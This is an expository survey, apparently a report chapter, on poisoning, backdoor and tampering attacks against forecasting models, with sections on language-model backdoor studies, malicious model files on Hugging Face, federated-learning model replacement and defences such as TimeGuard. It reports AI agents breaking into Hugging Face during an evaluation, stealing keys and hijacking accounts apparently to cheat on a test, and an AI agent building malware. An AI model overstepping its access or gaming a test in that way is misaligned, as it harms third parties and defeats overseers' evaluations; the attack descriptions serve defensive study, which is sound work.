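BackTime, BadTime and the delayed attack are all designed to make the forecast follow a shape that the attacker chose in advance, such as a cone. A forecast can follow that shape perfectly without costing the victim anything. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces GridTroj, an attack designed around the cost to the victim instead.

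The GridTroj study simulated local electricity networks with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and charging points for electric cars. The operator forecasts the next day, makes a plan, and then has to carry it out in whatever conditions occur. GridTroj changes one part of the forecast at a time, by up to 30%, to find the hours when an error is most expensive. It then searches past records for the stretches of real data that would do the most damage if the operator expected them at those hours, and adjusts them to be slightly more harmful. It chooses which channels to falsify by adding, at each step, the one that raises the cost most. It trains the backdoor after making these choices.

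When the operator's task was to minimise the day's running costs, forecasts from a clean model led to costs 1.3% above the best possible. BackTime raised this to 13.3% and GridTroj to 18.5%. In a harder task, which also included car charging and voltage limits, the figures were 3.1% for the clean model, 17.2% for BackTime and 27.8% for GridTroj. When the researchers kept GridTroj's training method but chose targets the way BackTime does, the 27.8% fell to 17.7%, so the choice of target seems to account for most of the extra damage GridTroj did compared with BackTime.

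In one comparison, GridTroj moved the forecast less than BackTime did but caused a larger loss. For a given amount of deviation, it did 1.3 to 2 times as much damage, depending on the task. A wrong forecast costs money only if it changes a decision that the operator can't cheaply reverse. On one simulated day, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the operator didn't charge the batteries enough beforehand and then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. The voltage equipment settings depended on the same forecast but didn't change.

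A smaller forecast error can do more damage than a larger one. The factories in Kortmann and Cramer's study lost more from an upside-down price forecast than from a less accurate one, and ordering rules can have a similar effect. Suppose a supermarket buys fresh soup in crates of 100 pots and rounds up. If it needs 210 pots, a false forecast of 290 doesn't change the order, because both numbers round up to three crates. If it needs 195, a false forecast of 205 raises the order from two crates to three, so an error of 10 pots leaves the shop with 100 extra pots.

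An attacker has to know the ordering rule to exploit this. GridTroj assumes the attacker can see the inputs and outputs of the whole planning process, which is a generous assumption. But suppliers would already know part of the rule, because they often set the crate sizes, minimum orders and delivery days.

GridTroj was also harder to detect. Two detectors had AUCs of about 0.50 against it, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 against BackTime. Chen and colleagues report that BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced physically impossible data, such as solar power at night. GridTroj almost never did, because it takes its targets from real records.

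### What the attacker would need in a shop

To use one of these backdoors against a retailer, an attacker has to alter a lot of historical data before the company trains its model, then insert the trigger into the live data at the right moment. An employee of a planning vendor or someone with a stolen password for the account that holds the sales records might be able to do both. A supplier of weather data could do both within its own feed, but it could not insert the false future values into the sales figures, which these attacks require.

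An attacker who can only buy soup at the shop would struggle to produce the trigger. In the experiments, the attacker replaces the recorded values. A shopper can add to the day's sales but can't cancel other people's purchases, and won't know the total until the shop closes. If daily sales of fresh soup have a standard deviation of 20 pots, BackTime's limit keeps each trigger value within 4 pots of the last true figure. Normal variation in other customers' purchases would obscure such small changes.

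BackTime's limits also keep the damage small. At 0.4 standard deviations, the target pattern can add at most 8 pots to a forecast of 100. In the earlier fresh-soup example, that increase would raise the expected cost of over- and under-ordering from 43.6 to 46.9, or about 7%. An attacker could plant a bigger pattern, but would have to write it into the sales history repeatedly without anyone questioning it.

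Sales histories are also shorter than traffic records. PEMS03 has about 15,700 time steps for training, and 3% of them is about 470. Three years of daily sales for one product contain 1,096 time steps, and 3% of them is 33. With eleven false values for each of those 33, the attacker would have to rewrite 363 days, almost a year of the record. If the model covers many products, the attacker could perhaps spread the stretches of false values among them.

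I found no published test of these backdoors on retail sales, orders or deliveries. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on pretrained time-series models, which it included in its tests of a defence against backdoors. The tests also included series of counts, a form that sales records also take. But a company that uses Chronos-2 unchanged never trains it on its own records, so poisoning those records can't plant a lasting backdoor in the model's parameters. The attacker would have to tamper with Amazon's training data or the model file.

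BackTime, BadTime, the delayed attack and GridTroj also target neural networks. A boosted-tree model would need several successive splits to detect a four-value trigger, which seems harder to learn by accident, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned items matters

A manufacturer that pools sales records from 50 retailers dilutes any false data that one of them sends. This dilution protects against a backdoor only if the attacker must poison a certain share of the training data. Pooling makes no difference if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, regardless of the size of the dataset.

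In language models, whether an attacker can plant a hidden trigger seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues used training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 250 poisoned documents were enough each time, although their share of the data shrank by a factor of more than 40.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German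 instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the user's message mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training for the same number of steps on only the poisoned lists produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

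They found something similar in a small image classifier. After they gave it 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", it misread 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this share to 60.5%.

Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the odd behaviour depends on the trigger or on the task itself. Clean examples of the same task show that it depends on the trigger. If every week in the supermarket's table contained the trigger and was followed by triple demand, the model would learn that soup sells very well, and nothing in the data would lead it to connect this with the trigger. This worked only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, and the attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

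There are good reasons to doubt that either result carries over to sales forecasts. An attacker can give a language model a trigger that hardly ever appears in normal text. A forecasting trigger is a small fluctuation in a noisy series, so a long sales history will contain similar fluctuations that are followed by normal sales. Each is a training example that contradicts the backdoor, and a longer history contains more of them. Nguyen and colleagues derived a limit on how far a simplified forecasting model can miss the attacker's target. Part of this limit grows with the ratio of clean to poisoned windows, multiplied by the similarity between the triggered input and the closest clean window. By this reasoning, the poisoned share of the data matters little if the trigger is unlike anything in the clean data, but matters a lot if the trigger is designed to look like noise.

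Clarke and colleagues had to add contrast, but a sales history already contains it because most weeks have no trigger. Their result matters more for checking data. A retailer that tests a new supplier's records by training a model on them alone might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by combining them with other suppliers' records.

Experiments on forecasting haven't shown whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. BackTime still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the share of time steps chosen for poisoning to 1.5%, and BadTime still worked with 1% of the training windows poisoned, or about 85 windows. The dataset stayed the same size in both cases, so the number and the share fell together. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to keep the number of triggers fixed and lengthen the clean record,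 as Souly and colleagues did with text.

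## Altering the model itself

An attacker who can change a saved model can change its forecasts without falsifying any sales records. Checks on the training data won't detect this, so the company has to notice the change in the model's file or in its forecasts.

### One edited parameter

Suppose the supermarket's soup model multiplies normal demand by e^0.30, or 1.35, in weeks with a promotion. If a normal week sells 100 tins, the model forecasts 135 for a promotion week. An attacker changes 0.30 to 0.20 in the saved file. The multiplier falls to e^0.20, or 1.22, and the forecast falls to 122 tins, a cut of 9.5%. Forecasts for other weeks stay the same.

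If one week in twenty has a promotion, the total forecast for twenty weeks falls from 2,035 tins to 2,022, or about 0.6%. An overall accuracy test may well miss this. If the forecasts are normally off by an average of 15 tins a week, the edit can raise that average to 15.6 at most, because it changes only one forecast in twenty, by 13 tins.

The supermarket is more likely to detect the shortfall if it tests promotion weeks separately, but with a single product this could take years. If promotion forecasts typically miss by 20% in either direction, the supermarket has to average about 18 promotions before it can distinguish a 9.5% shortfall from chance. At one promotion every twenty weeks, that takes about seven years. If 200 products share the parameter, about ten are on promotion in any week, so two weeks of sales might be enough, as long as the errors don't all have the same cause, such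 as a heatwave.

Comparing files is much quicker. A program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from every byte of a file, and changing one parameter produces a different hash. The supermarket can store the hash when training ends and compare it with a new hash before each forecast. This fails if the attacker can also replace the stored hash, which signing the file is meant to prevent.

Retraining removes most of the damage too, because the training program re-estimates the promotion effect from the sales records. Some can remain if the low forecast left the shelf empty. Suppose the supermarket stocked only 122 tins for a promotion when customers wanted 135. The tills recorded 122, which implies an effect of 0.20. Averaging this with ten earlier promotions that had the true effect of 0.30 gives a new parameter of 0.29. To keep the forecast low, the attacker would have to edit the file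 after every round of training or alter the training program.

The edit is easy in a linear model because one parameter stands for promotions. In a boosted-tree model, the attacker would have to find the groups that contain promotion weeks and lower the value for each. A neural network usually has no parameter with such a clear meaning, so the attacker would more likely train a copy of the network a little further on false data and replace the original with it. The new file can have the same name, size and format, but its hash will differ. Nobody appears to have reported an edit like this in a commercial forecasting system, but undetected edits would not be reported.

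A hash of the file doesn't cover the copy of the model in the computer's memory. Memory stores each parameter as a row of bits (ones and zeros), and a program that rapidly reads one part of a memory chip can sometimes flip a bit in a neighbouring part, a fault called Rowhammer. In the usual 32-bit format, a single flip can turn 0.30 into 0.15 or into a number with 39 digits, though most flips make little difference. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced an image classifier to guessing by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on the memory of a graphics card. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model, so an employee or someone with a stolen password would find it far easier to edit the file. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and reloading the model from its file removes any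 that remain.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code as well as give bad forecasts. Many Python programs save models with pickle, the language's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can run any code the file's author chooses. The popular model-saving tool joblib is built on pickle, and its manual page, *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, describes loading as safe only for files that users produced themselves. *Model persistence*, the guidance for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends ONNX as an alternative for people who only need a model's predictions, and skops for people who need the full Python object but are unsure where the file came from.

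A supermarket that trains its own tree models and saves them with joblib mainly has to worry about who can write to its storage. If an attacker replaces a model file with a malicious one, the forecasting server runs the attacker's code the next time it loads the model. That code can access whatever the server can, perhaps including the sales history and the ordering system. A company that downloads models also has to trust the publisher and the website that hosts them.

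The largest such website is Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The same paper cites a finding that monthly downloads of pickle models from the site rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. A safer format, safetensors, stores a model's parameters without any instructions to run, but many publishers haven't switched. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month existed only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Publishers who do switch often leave the old pickle file next to the new one.

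Hugging Face scans and labels pickle files, but the labels are hard to act on. *DITTO* (2026) examined about 10,000 popular, recently created repositories and found 9,544 pickle files. The site had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and 685 had no valid scan result. Developers who see warnings on nearly a third of files will probably learn to ignore them.

Scanners can also miss malicious files. In February 2025 the software-security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code in deliberately broken pickle files. Python ran the code before reaching the broken part of the file, but the site's scanner couldn't read the files properly. ReversingLabs also criticised the scanner for relying on a list of dangerous functions, since an attacker can look for one that isn't on the list. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered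 on Hugging Face* reports that the code was designed to give the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded either model.

### Impersonated publishers

An attacker can avoid what the scanners mainly check by persuading people to run an ordinary program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to start a program that came with the model. On Windows, this program installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

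The fake OpenAI repository was the top trending repository on Hugging Face before the site removed it in May 2026. It received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, concluded that somebody had almost certainly inflated these figures, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed two simple patterns. Popularity is therefore a poor check, since a developer who chose the most popular version of a model would have been drawn to the fake. Checking the publisher's account against OpenAI's website would have exposed it.

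In November 2026, malspark, which searches published models for malware, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that it found five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two had a remote-control program hidden in the model file. The same month, the security company JFrog traced a fake language model to an AI agent that had tested its password-stealing code on its own computer and published its own keys by mistake. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a second fake from the same account drew no warning even though it contained no parameters. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

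Other scans have flagged far more than five models in 3.27 million. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. Many of these issues are presumably risky practices, such as using functions that an attacker could abuse, rather than attacks. But the count of five probably leaves out some real attacks.

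All these attackers seem to have wanted passwords or control of computers. None of the reports describes altered parameters or a forecasting model. Stolen passwords still matter to a retailer, because a thief with the key to its model storage can edit the promotion parameter later.

### Where pretrained forecasting models come from

Users get the main pretrained time-series models from the same website, Hugging Face. *WhatIf-Bench* (October 2026), a comparison of forecasting models, used seven that anyone can download there, including Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3, NX-AI's TiRex-2 and Mistral's Timestral. New versions appear often. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) gives 31 August 2026 as the release date of TimesFM-3, so a company that wanted to use it for that autumn's forecasts had little time to test it.

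Ansari and colleagues published Chronos-2 in the safetensors format, according to their model card, so loading its parameters doesn't run hidden code. But someone who took over the publisher's account could still upload a valid safetensors file with altered parameters, and a scanner that looks for malicious code wouldn't detect the change.

Users may download a model without noticing. In *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a tutorial for Amazon's open-source forecasting library AutoGluon, the log shows the program contacting Hugging Face and loading the parameters automatically. If a company lets such a program take the latest version, it can receive a replaced model without anyone deciding to install it. The company can avoid this by specifying an exact version or keeping its own copy.

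A company can also run every new model file on the same few hundred old sales histories and compare the forecasts with those from the previous file. Two copies of the same model should agree almost exactly. This test would catch a model that forecasts badly in general, or one that underestimates the effect of promotions if the histories include promotions. It would miss a backdoor unless the histories contained the trigger, and researchers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test.

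### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker inside Hugging Face's own systems might be able to replace many publishers' models at once. In July 2026 AI agents broke into those systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the agents got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets. It says they then collected passwords and keys and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

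The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several keys used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked its published software and found it clean. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. These seemed connected to the test the agents were taking, and Hugging Face believes the whole break-in was an attempt to cheat on it.

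The available evidence suggests that nobody who downloaded a forecasting model that month received an altered one, but the agents may have come fairly close to being able to alter the site's software. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they obtained permission to change some of the company's source code, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it released. An attacker who wanted to alter models rather than cheat in a test might have used that access differently. A company that doubts its current model file can compare the file's hash with that of a copy it downloaded before 9 July.

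Stealing a publisher's account is a simpler way to replace a model. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked two user accounts at Hugging Face and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who examined this activity found no evidence that it led to a breach. If the accounts had belonged to a publisher of forecasting models, the agents could presumably have uploaded new versions of the models the same way the publisher does.

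### Compromised code libraries

A training program loads dozens of code libraries that other people maintain, and any of them could interfere with the model. On 30 April 2026 the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code. Their advisory, republished as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), says the code appeared to collect passwords and access keys. The maintainers blocked both versions and told users to go back to 2.6.1, replace any key that might have leaked and rebuild affected computers from a clean state.

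This incident was more relevant to forecasting than the fake language models were. PyTorch Forecasting, a library of neural forecasting models, depends on the Lightning framework, according to release notes collected by Safety, a company that tracks vulnerabilities in Python software. Forecasting teams that used the library therefore had to check which version of Lightning they had installed. The advisory doesn't mention tampering with models.

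Malicious code in a training library could change a model's parameters just before the program saves them, so the company would record the hash of an already altered model. Unlike an edit to a saved file, this change would pass every later hash comparison, and retraining with the same library would produce another altered model. To detect it, the company would have to train again on the same data with an older version of the library, or with different software, and compare the results. For a linear model, the two sets of parameters should match almost exactly. Neural networks start from random parameters, so two training runs can differ without any tampering, and a small deliberate change could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

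### Training a model together

Companies can train a model jointly without showing one another their sales. In federated learning, each partner starts with the same parameters, trains a copy on its own records and sends a coordinator only the change in each parameter, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the shared parameters and sends everyone the result for the next round. The method suits linear models and neural networks, whose parameters can sensibly be averaged, better than boosted trees. The retailer and manufacturer that Weisz and colleagues studied pooled their records instead, and Ocado likewise trains one network on its clients' pooled sales.

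With n partners, the rule for each parameter is:

new value = old value + (sum of all updates) ÷ n

Suppose ten retailers share a model whose promotion parameter is 0.30. Nine are honest, and their updates run evenly from −0.02 to +0.02, so they add up to zero. The tenth wants the parameter to be 0.20. If it sends an update of −0.10, averaging the ten updates shrinks the change to −0.01 and the parameter becomes 0.29. So it sends −1.00, ten times the change it wants, and the parameter becomes 0.20.

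The dishonest partner can do this to every parameter at once. It trains whatever model it likes, subtracts the shared model's parameters from its own, and multiplies the differences by n. The other partners' updates add a small error, but those updates usually shrink near the end of training. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) called this model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and used it on image and text models, where one malicious participant in a single round was enough to plant a backdoor.

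Many coordinators give more weight to partners with more records. A retailer with a quarter of all the records would then only have to multiply its changes by four. It may also be able to exaggerate its record count, since nobody else can see its data.

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on electricity systems, that joint training reduces the effect of any one contaminated participant but also gives attackers more places to interfere. Joint training does reduce the effect of a partner that trains honestly on bad data, because its update is about the same size as everyone else's, but this protection doesn't hold against a partner that can send any values it likes.

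### Limiting what one partner can do

The coordinator can limit the size of each update (clipping) or replace the average with the median, the middle value when the updates are sorted. The table shows what happens in the example if the tenth retailer sends −1.00.

| How the coordinator combines updates | Promotion parameter after one round | Change in promotion forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.2000 | −9.5% |
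| Average, with each update clipped to 0.02 | 0.2980 | −0.20% |
| Median | 0.2975 | −0.25% |

An attacker can send a clipped update in every round. If the other retailers did nothing, lowering the parameter by 0.002 a round would bring it down to 0.20 in 50 rounds. But honest retailers with promotion records will pull it back up. If each one's training moves the parameter halfway back towards 0.30 in every round, the parameter settles at about 0.296, and promotion forecasts are only 0.4% too low.

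Honest retailers' updates don't counteract the attacker's if only the attacker has relevant records. Suppose the model has a parameter for cold weeks in a region where no honest retailer has shops. The honest retailers' updates to that parameter are zero, so clipping slows the attacker but doesn't stop it. Taking the median update does stop it, because the median of nine zeros and one false update is zero. But the median would equally ignore an honest retailer that had the only true records of cold weeks in the region, much as TRIM discarded the true cold weeks in the soup table. The median also fails once half the partners send false updates.

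Both defences require the coordinator to do more than add up the updates. Because an update can reveal something about a company's sales, some systems encrypt the updates so that the coordinator learns only their sum. The coordinator then can't take a median, and it can clip only if each partner proves that its update is within the limit.

Researchers have tested some of this on electricity demand. Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Qureshi, Kim and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks against Federated Learning in Load Forecasting of Smart Energy*, in which some participants sent poisoned updates for a neural network that forecasts demand. Qureshi and colleagues proposed a detector that groups similar updates to separate out the false ones. In *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022) had each participant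 send only the direction in which a parameter should move, so that a large false update counted no more than a small one. They reported that this withstood several kinds of false update better than ordinary averaging did. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on retail demand.

### Whether these attacks are realistic

Early experiments often let the attacker control a large share of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that this is unrealistic for systems that train on millions of phones, where an attacker might control 0.1% of participants or less. They found that at such levels, simple defences that need little computation, such as clipping, made joint training highly robust, even against new attacks they designed themselves.

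Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) disagreed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Their attacker adds fake participants, which costs much less than hijacking real phones. Earlier attacks often pushed the model in different directions in different rounds, so their effects partly cancelled out. The new attack pushes in the same direction every round and needs no knowledge of the honest participants' updates. It broke eight defences in their tests. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how easily an attacker can enrol fake participants, which depends on how carefully the operator checks who joins.

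One dishonest partner makes up a larger share of a group of retailers than of a network of phones. In a group of ten, it is 10% of the participants, a hundred times the highest share that Shejwalkar's group considered realistic. But a retailer can't easily invent other retailers, and it has signed a contract with partners who know its name and could sue. An outsider would first have to break into one of the ten companies. Shejwalkar's group also studied only attacks that make a model worse in general, so their result is less reassuring about a partner that wants to spoil one region's forecasts for cold weeks, where few of the others have any records to pull the parameter back.

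## Why poisoned data and models are hard to detect

A company looking for poisoned data has to tell it apart from ordinary mistakes in its records and real changes in demand, both of which are common in retail data. Even with clean records, the company could still miss an attack, because researchers have built poisoned data that passes common filters and have proved that testing cannot find some backdoors.

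### Errors in ordinary stock records

The best measurements of errors in retail stock records come from stock counts, in which staff check the computer's figure against the goods in the shop. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong.

Newer studies have found much the same. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the stock records for about 65% of products in 11 shops of a large British supermarket chain. The median error was 4 units where the record was too low and 3 units where it was too high. ECR, a retail industry group, reports errors for about 60% of products at seven large European retailers. Theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and mistakes at the till contribute to these errors.

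Retailers don't agree on how large an error in an inventory record must be before it matters. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, interviewed 25 retail executives and reviewed 37 papers. The most common measures only classify records as right or wrong, and 9 of the 47 measures in the papers showed whether a record was too high or too low. Accidental errors go both ways, whereas an attacker who wants empty shelves would make many records too high. A company that tracks only the share of wrong records could miss that pattern.

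Demand models learn mainly from sales, not stock records. But the ordering rule subtracts recorded stock from the forecast, and a company often uses the same record to decide whether a day without sales means there was no demand or the shelf was empty.

Many accidental errors are predictable. Cardiff University (2026) describes a model, based on 1.3 million stock-count observations from six grocers, that selects which products staff should count first. It correctly identifies genuine errors about nine times out of ten. However, such a model learns where accidents tend to happen, so an attacker could choose a product that accidents rarely affect, which staff would count less often.

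### Real changes that look like attacks

Empty shelves distort sales records every day. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, published hourly sales of 863 fresh products from 898 outlets in 18 Chinese cities. Less than 2% of products were usually out of stock after restocking at 6 a.m., but this rose to 26% by 8 p.m., so evening sales understated demand. Forecasts based on the uncorrected sales were 7.37% too low on average, and estimating the unrecorded demand first removed nearly all of this bias. The 7.37% error arose without an attacker, yet it was about half the 15% cut that the attacker in Naveiro's supermarket example wanted.

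Weekly records make these gaps harder to see. According to Wang and colleagues, running out of stock for one day typically lowers a week's sales by only 10%, a drop that bad weather or a competitor's offer could also cause.

The effects of promotions vary even more. In the same data, the median promotion multiplied sales by 1.43, but the multipliers for the middle half of promotions ranged from 1.05 to 2.06. If the supermarket normally sells 100 tins of soup, an attacker could change a promotion week's record from 143 to 107 and stay within that range. A filter strict enough to catch the change would also remove many real promotions, and the model needs those to learn how promotions affect sales. Lasting changes cause a similar problem, because a new competitor next door can produce the same slow decline in sales that Naveiro's attacker used to get past the monitor.

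### Most alarms are false

Poisoned records are probably rare, which makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 0.1% of a company's one million records, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned records but wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It would flag about 20,900 records, of which only 950 are poisoned.

| | Records | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 1,000 | 950 |
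| Clean | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

Only 4.5% of the alarms are right. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. If the same detector were used to find ordinary stock errors, with 65% of records wrong, about 99% of its alarms would be right.

For half the alarms to be right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to below 0.1%. It could also run a second detector on the flagged records. If this detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, 69% of the remaining alarms would be right. But both detectors would probably wrongly flag the same promotions and heatwaves. Real detectors can also be much less accurate. One flagged BackTime's poisoned time points barely more often than clean ones.

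Counting alarms by source can help. If all 1,000 poisoned records came from a supplier that provided 10,000 in total, that supplier would set off about 1,130 alarms, compared with 200 for an honest supplier of the same size. But if an attacker needed only 20 false records, the count would rise from 200 to about 219, which is within normal variation. In the soup table, four false rows were enough to spoil the forecast for cold weeks.

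### Tests that use the same false records

Companies usually test a new model on records kept out of training. This test can't detect poisoning if the attacker has falsified those records too. Suppose the supermarket sells 160 tins of soup in a cold week, but someone with access to the sales records always changes the figure to 100. A model trained on these records forecasts 100 and makes no error in the test, because the held-out cold weeks also show 100. An accurate model would forecast 160 and appear to be wrong by 60 tins, so a company comparing the two would choose the poisoned one.

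Test records from an independent source would expose this attack if they included cold weeks, but they are less useful against a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, point out that random spot checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs. If a trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 stretches of sales history, a test on 500 stretches has about a 5% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the company would see one bad forecast among 500.

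A wrong order can also be hard to detect when it is too small. Sales can't exceed the stock, so the low sales seem to confirm the forecast. When an order is too large, staff can see the unsold soup.

The stock record may also be wrong and fail to show that the shelf was empty. Suppose the shop reorders soup when its recorded stock falls to 10 tins. The record shows 12, but thieves have taken all of them. Nobody can buy soup, so the record stays at 12 and the system never places an order. Researchers call this inventory freezing. The sales history then shows weeks of zero sales with stock apparently on the shelf, and a model may learn that demand has disappeared. An attacker who could edit stock records could cause the same problem by adding 12 tins to the record, without changing the forecasting model.

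Physical counts break this cycle. After a full count at one shop, Rekik and colleagues estimated that sales rose by about 11% over two months, all of it from products whose recorded stock had been too high. ECR's larger study found increases of 4% to 8%, but in that study records that were too low also hurt sales.

### Thirteen defences against backdoors

*Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert and Zhang, 2023) describes an early defence for forecasting models, designed to find and repair false data in mobile phone network traffic. A classifier was used to find altered series, a second neural network to remove the changes, and an ordinary model to make the forecast. The best version kept up to 92% of the original model's performance on clean data. On altered data, its mean squared error was up to 2.5 times lower than that of models trained to withstand false inputs.

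The attack that Ilbert and Zhang call poisoning mainly falsified a trained model's input data. The changes were large, at 10% to 40% of the full range of traffic, and the classifier had trained on the same kind of attack, whereas a company seldom knows in advance what kind to look for.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of defences against forecasting backdoors. They adapted thirteen existing methods, most of them designed for classifiers. They applied ten before, during or after training and used the other three to check the inputs each time the model made a forecast. The tests covered three kinds of neural network on traffic, weather and electricity-transformer data.

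The next table shows how the ten training defences and TimeGuard, the researchers' own method, performed against BackTime on the PEMS03 traffic data. A good defence keeps error low on clean inputs and moves forecasts away from the attacker's target when the trigger is present.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from attacker's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out whole windows (three methods) | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 |
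| Reconstructing the trigger (one method) | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Sorting windows by training error (two methods) | 18.8–19.2 | 14.5–15.9 |
| Repairing the trained model with clean data (three methods) | 18.6–18.9 | 18.2–19.7 |
| PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor of its own | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Filtering mostly failed because BackTime falsifies only some of the channels. In a retailer's window of twelve weeks of sales for 100 products, each product's sales are one channel. If an attacker has falsified the sales of three products, a filter that gives the whole window one score averages those three channels with 97 normal ones, so the window looks normal. If the filter removes the window, it also discards the 97 good channels. Reconstructing the trigger is hard for the same reason, because the search spreads the trigger across channels that never contained it.

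Training error also failed to reveal poisoning in forecasting, because the error on poisoned windows soon became similar to the error on clean ones. Some defences for image classifiers set aside the examples with the lowest early error, since the trigger is such an easy clue that a classifier often learns backdoored pictures unusually quickly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that forecasting differs partly because the model predicts quantities, not categories, which encourages it to fit poisoned windows about as closely as clean ones. They also suggest that overlapping windows blur the difference further because they contain fragments of the trigger or target pattern, which are hard to predict.

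All four methods that partly worked needed some data the company already knew was clean. Checking inputs at forecast time did little better than guessing. The best of the three methods for doing this had an average AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. One of the three increased the time for 200 traffic forecasts from 2.5 seconds to 278 seconds.

### Judging each series separately

TimeGuard decides separately for each channel and each window whether to use the data in training. In a retailer's model, it could reject twelve weeks of soup sales and keep the bread sales from the same weeks. It doesn't require any data known to be clean.

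TimeGuard first uses two tests to choose a small pool of data that looks trustworthy. One test trains a second network to reconstruct earlier values from later ones. A backdoor teaches the model that the trigger leads to the target pattern, but it needn't create an equally clear link in reverse. TimeGuard therefore favors windows that the second network reconstructs well.

The other test checks for windows that are too similar to one another. Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that a backdoor works best when its poisoned windows closely resemble each other. TimeGuard compares each window with its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours, giving most weight to values around the point where history ends and the forecast begins. A window scores higher if it is relatively different from its neighbours. Each test keeps a fifth of the data, and the starting pool contains only the windows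 that pass both.

The forecasting model trains on this pool for ten passes. Over the next 90, TimeGuard gradually enlarges the pool to half of the data. At each update, it finds the windows that differ most from their neighbours and, from these, adds the ones with the lowest training error. If it used training error alone, poisoned windows could get back in once the model had learned to predict them.

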